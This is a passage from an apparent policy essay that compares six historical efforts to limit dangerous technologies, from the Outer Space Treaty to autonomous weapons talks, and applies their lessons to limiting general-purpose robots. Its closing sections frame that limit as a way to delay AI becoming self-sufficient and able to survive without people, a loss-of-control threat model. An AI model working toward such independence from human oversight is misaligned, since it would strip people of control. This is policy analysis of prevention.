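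Finally, Hiroshima had shown everyone what an atomic bomb could do. Within ten months the American government was proposing that an international body own the dangerous parts of the world's atomic industry, which would have seemed absurd before the war. Advocates of slowing robots have no comparable event to point to, and would have to persuade governments to act before one happened.

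## Other periods when a dangerous technology could still be limited

The atomic monopoly began after atomic bombs had already destroyed two cities. In six later cases, people had a chance to limit a technology before it spread or did its worst damage. They took that chance with the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, the pause on recombinant DNA research and the treaty to protect the ozone layer. They missed it, or nearly did, with multiple-warhead missiles, biological weapons and autonomous weapons. The cases differ in how visible the deadline was, how many parties had to agree, whether anyone could check compliance, and what the leading party gave up.

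### Nuclear weapons in orbit

In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The explosion damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit. Military planners were also studying satellites that could drop nuclear bombs on the Earth. Nobody knew when the first might be launched, but only the United States and the Soviet Union were able to launch one.

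Inspection was the main obstacle to a ban on bombs in orbit. *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025) reports that a committee of President Kennedy's advisers unanimously opposed the ban. They feared that inspectors would learn about American spy satellites, and that no one could detect a bomb once it was in orbit. Kennedy overruled them. In September 1963 an American official privately told a Soviet diplomat that the United States would not insist on inspection, and the Soviet foreign minister soon proposed a ban. The United Nations adopted a resolution that October, and the Outer Space Treaty made the ban law in 1967.

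According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Outer Space Treaty*, American officials thought their tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit. The systems could not show what was inside a satellite. As far as anyone knows, the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit has held. In 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, which President Putin denied.

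Neither country gave up much. *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space policy, quotes a 1955 government report that said satellites would "always be a poor choice" for attacking targets on Earth. In 1958 the deputy secretary of defense forbade the Air Force to include orbital bombing in its plans, although some generals objected. The treaty also did not restrict the weapons both countries relied on. Nuclear missiles could still pass through space on the way to their targets, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* points out.

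In 1968 the Soviet Union deployed a missile that could enter orbit and come down before completing a full circuit. Soviet officials argued that the deployment did not break the treaty, and their view prevailed, according to The Space Review.

### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA combines genes from different species. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to give *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, genes from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Another biologist warned that the altered bacteria might spread cancer, and Mertz dropped the experiment. By 1973 other researchers had put antibiotic-resistance genes into *E. coli*.

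In July 1974 Berg and other leading scientists published a letter asking colleagues to stop the experiments the group considered most worrying until a conference could assess the risks. Scientists everywhere complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. About 150 of them met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975 and decided to resume most work under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, issued guidelines in July 1976. The most dangerous permitted experiments required airlocks and protective clothing. Some required bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

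The pause worked without laboratory inspections because the field was small and its leaders had asked for the pause. Later, the NIH could withhold funding from anyone who broke its guidelines. The leading scientists stopped certain experiments for about seven months, and within a few years experience showed that the dangers were minimal.

The rules came under strain once there was money to make. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause. Both named inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had signed Berg's letter. Boyer helped found Genentech in 1976. In early 1977, researchers at his university who were racing to clone the insulin gene used biological material that the NIH had not yet certified. They kept working with the results after discovering the mistake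 and destroyed them only later. Genentech legally avoided the guidelines, which covered natural DNA, by building an artificial insulin gene.

The guidelines did not end the public argument either. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes about five years of angry hearings, draft laws and lawsuits. But Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local rules around Boston made it possible for commercial biotechnology to operate there.

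### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy part of the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In 1987, before scientists had proved that CFCs caused this loss, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

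Of the six cases, CFCs had the largest established industry. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont made about a quarter. DuPont had resisted strict limits, but in 1986 it accepted the idea of an international limit. It was developing substitutes to sell instead, and the limit would also bind its foreign competitors.

The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so a country that depended on imports had reason to join. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and later a fund to help them pay for the change. As substitutes improved, governments tightened the phase-out schedule, and by 1996 rich countries had ended nearly all CFC production. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

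Governments reported their own production and trade, but scientists could check the total by sampling the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell. The cheating only slightly slowed the recovery of the ozone layer.

### Multiple-warhead missiles

In August 1968 the United States began testing missiles that could each drop several nuclear warheads on different targets. These missiles made a surprise attack more tempting, because a few of them could destroy many of the other side's missiles on the ground. Only two governments would have had to agree to a ban, and the deadline for it was unusually clear.

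*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) explains that American officials thought they could use satellites and radar to monitor a ban on testing missiles with several independently targeted warheads. A ban on deploying them would have required inspectors to look inside missiles and count the warheads, which the Soviet Union would not allow. The two sides therefore had to agree on a test ban before either had done enough tests to have a working weapon. By June 1969 the United States had made seven test flights and planned 21 more over the next year.

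Some officials saw the deadline. Gerard Smith, who led the American arms control agency, proposed that both countries "stop where we are", with no multiple warheads and no missile defences. President Nixon forbade him to offer this to the Soviet Union. When Congress and the public pressed for a ban, Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger prepared one that required on-site inspections, so that the Soviet government would refuse it.

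The United States began deploying missiles with multiple warheads in 1970, and the 1972 agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) did not limit the number of warheads per missile. Kissinger told senators that the American lead would last. The Soviet Union began deploying its own multiple-warhead missiles in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions* says the two countries added 12,000 warheads over the decade after SALT. Kissinger later said he wished he had thought more about the consequences.

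Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), doubts that anyone overlooked the risks of MIRVs. He thinks Nixon and Kissinger knew them and wanted to keep their freedom of action. The new missiles were a cheap answer to a Soviet build-up of 200 to 300 missiles a year, at a time when Congress did not want to spend more on defence. Krepon also quotes William Hyland, a close associate of Kissinger's, who called the refusal to limit MIRVs a fateful decision but doubted that Nixon could have won over both the Pentagon and the Soviet Union. No one made a serious offer, so it is impossible to know whether the Soviet government would have accepted one.

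### Biological weapons

The United States gave up far more in the case of biological weapons than in any of the other cases. In November 1969 it announced the end of its programme, then destroyed its stocks and converted the facilities. It still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Britain proposed a treaty that would ban research on biological weapons and allow on-site inspection, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions. Governments signed the resulting treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, in April 1972.

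A few months earlier, Soviet leaders had approved a huge expansion of their own programme. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) describes 40 to 50 facilities, some run by a nominally civilian organisation. Several plants were ready to produce thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. Western governments could not prove what the Soviets were doing until the director of a major laboratory defected to Britain in 1989. Russia admitted the programme in 1992, but its military laboratories stayed closed to foreign inspectors.

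Until 1971, American intelligence agencies used a double agent to tell the Soviet Union, falsely, that the United States still had a secret programme. This may have made matters worse, but Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that it did not influence the decision to cheat.

Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, consider the treaty a success. It has 188 parties, and no state is documented to have attacked another with a biological weapon since 1975. But their editorial leaves out the Soviet programme, which made biological weapons despite the treaty. According to CBW Events, a working group on the treaty still has verification on its agenda more than fifty years after the signing.

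### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons can find and attack targets with little or no human control. Governments discussed them in Geneva for 13 years before agreeing on 21 November 2026 to develop rules within two years. Around 100 countries wanted the rules to be legally binding, but the United States, Russia and Israel did not, and the agreement leaves the question open. *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (The News International, 2026) reports growing alarm about the use of such weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. It may therefore already be too late to limit them before anyone uses them.

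All 128 countries in the forum have to agree, so any of them can block a text. If each independently had a 1% chance of doing so, a text would pass only 28% of the time. The countries most likely to object are also those whose agreement matters most. The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) notes that states with the technology are the reluctant ones.

Some observers suggest negotiating elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on landmines did in the 1990s. Their talks quickly produced a treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. Checking compliance would be difficult in any forum, because a drone that chooses its own targets can look exactly like one that waits for a human order.

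### What the cases have in common

| Case | Deadline | Who had to agree | Could anyone check? | What the leader gave up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs in orbit | Vague | Two superpowers | Launches, but not cargo | A weapon few officials wanted | No known bomb in orbit |
| Recombinant DNA | Vague | Scientists in one field | Hardly, but a funder had power | Months of some experiments | Pause held, rules later relaxed |
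| CFCs | Uncertain, but damage was measurable | Main producing countries, then everyone | Mostly | A profitable product with substitutes | Production almost ended |
| Multiple warheads | Clear | Two superpowers | Tests, but not deployed weapons | Nothing | Thousands more warheads |
| Biological weapons | Vague | Two superpowers, then others | No | A whole weapons programme | Large secret Soviet programme |
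| Autonomous weapons | Perhaps already past | 128 countries | Hardly | Nothing so far | A promise to write rules |

Efforts to limit missiles with multiple warheads failed despite a clear deadline and a small number of negotiators. A treaty among many countries can succeed, as the CFC treaty did, at least when a few of those countries make most of the product. Inspection mattered less than American negotiators assumed when they proposed the Baruch Plan. Two treaties had no inspections, and the one that held banned a weapon that neither side badly wanted.

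The clearest pattern is that restraint required little sacrifice where it worked. The largest sacrifice was the United States giving up its biological weapons, and it did not persuade the Soviet Union to do the same.

Six cases are too few to prove any of this. Even if each of the four conditions in the table were a simple yes or no, six cases could cover at most six of the 16 possible combinations. The even split between successes and failures is also not evidence of how often restraint works, because the cases were chosen to illustrate both.

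Successful restraint is easy to forget. In 1959 the US Air Force completed a secret study of exploding an atomic bomb on the Moon, and the government decided not to do it. The decision involved no treaty or crisis, so few people would think to include it in a list like this one. Many failed attempts at restraint are also forgotten, because proposals that never reach negotiations leave little record.

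It is also hard to know how much a successful limit achieved. If neither superpower would have put nuclear weapons in orbit anyway, the Outer Space Treaty changed little. The danger that prompted the recombinant DNA pause turned out to be small, so the pause doesn't show whether scientists would have given up something both profitable and deadly.

### Which conditions hold for robots

Robots and automated factories resemble CFCs more than weapons, because private companies make them for ordinary customers. But DuPont could sell a new gas for the same refrigerators, while general-purpose robots may have no equally good substitute. Makers of single-purpose machines might support a limit on general-purpose ones, since they would gain customers. Such a limit would cost little for years if Lee is right that a simple machine with a human helper will long be cheaper for most jobs, but it would soon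 become very expensive if Cotra is right.

Most humanoid robots still do little useful work, so a rule that kept them from running chip factories and power stations without people would take almost nothing away from companies in 2026. Banning bombs in orbit was similar, because officials had dismissed those weapons. But Samsung already wants a fab without people by 2030, and it would oppose the rule more strongly as that date approached.

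The missile case suggests setting the limit at a stage that outsiders can observe. Inspectors can see a company build a robot factory or dismiss its maintenance crew. Once millions of general-purpose robots are working, it will be much harder to tell whether a software update would let them run a chip fab, just as satellite images could not show how many warheads a missile carried.

A limit on robots could start without the consent of 128 countries, because China, the United States and a few others make most of the important machines and parts. They could copy the Montreal Protocol and refuse to sell robots, precision gears or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. This would work only if China joined, because it already makes most of the industrial robots it installs. No single funder could enforce the rules as the NIH did, since private investors pay for much of the work.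 Companies would also look for ways around the rules, as Genentech did with its artificial gene.

A limit on robots might work despite some cheating. A few thousand secret robots would not make AI self-sufficient, just as one region's illegal CFCs did not destroy the ozone layer. But each ton of CFCs avoided helped the ozone layer a little, whereas AI either can or cannot survive without people. A partly obeyed robot limit might delay self-sufficiency by a few years and then fail completely.

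Not knowing when the window will end is another difficulty. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before the science was settled, and agreed to review it at least every four years. Robots could multiply too fast for that schedule. If their number doubled every year, there would be 16 times as many after four years. If it doubled every six months, as humanoid production recently has, there would be 256 times as many. Negotiators would have to agree in advance on limits that tightened automatically, or meet far more often than they do about ozone.
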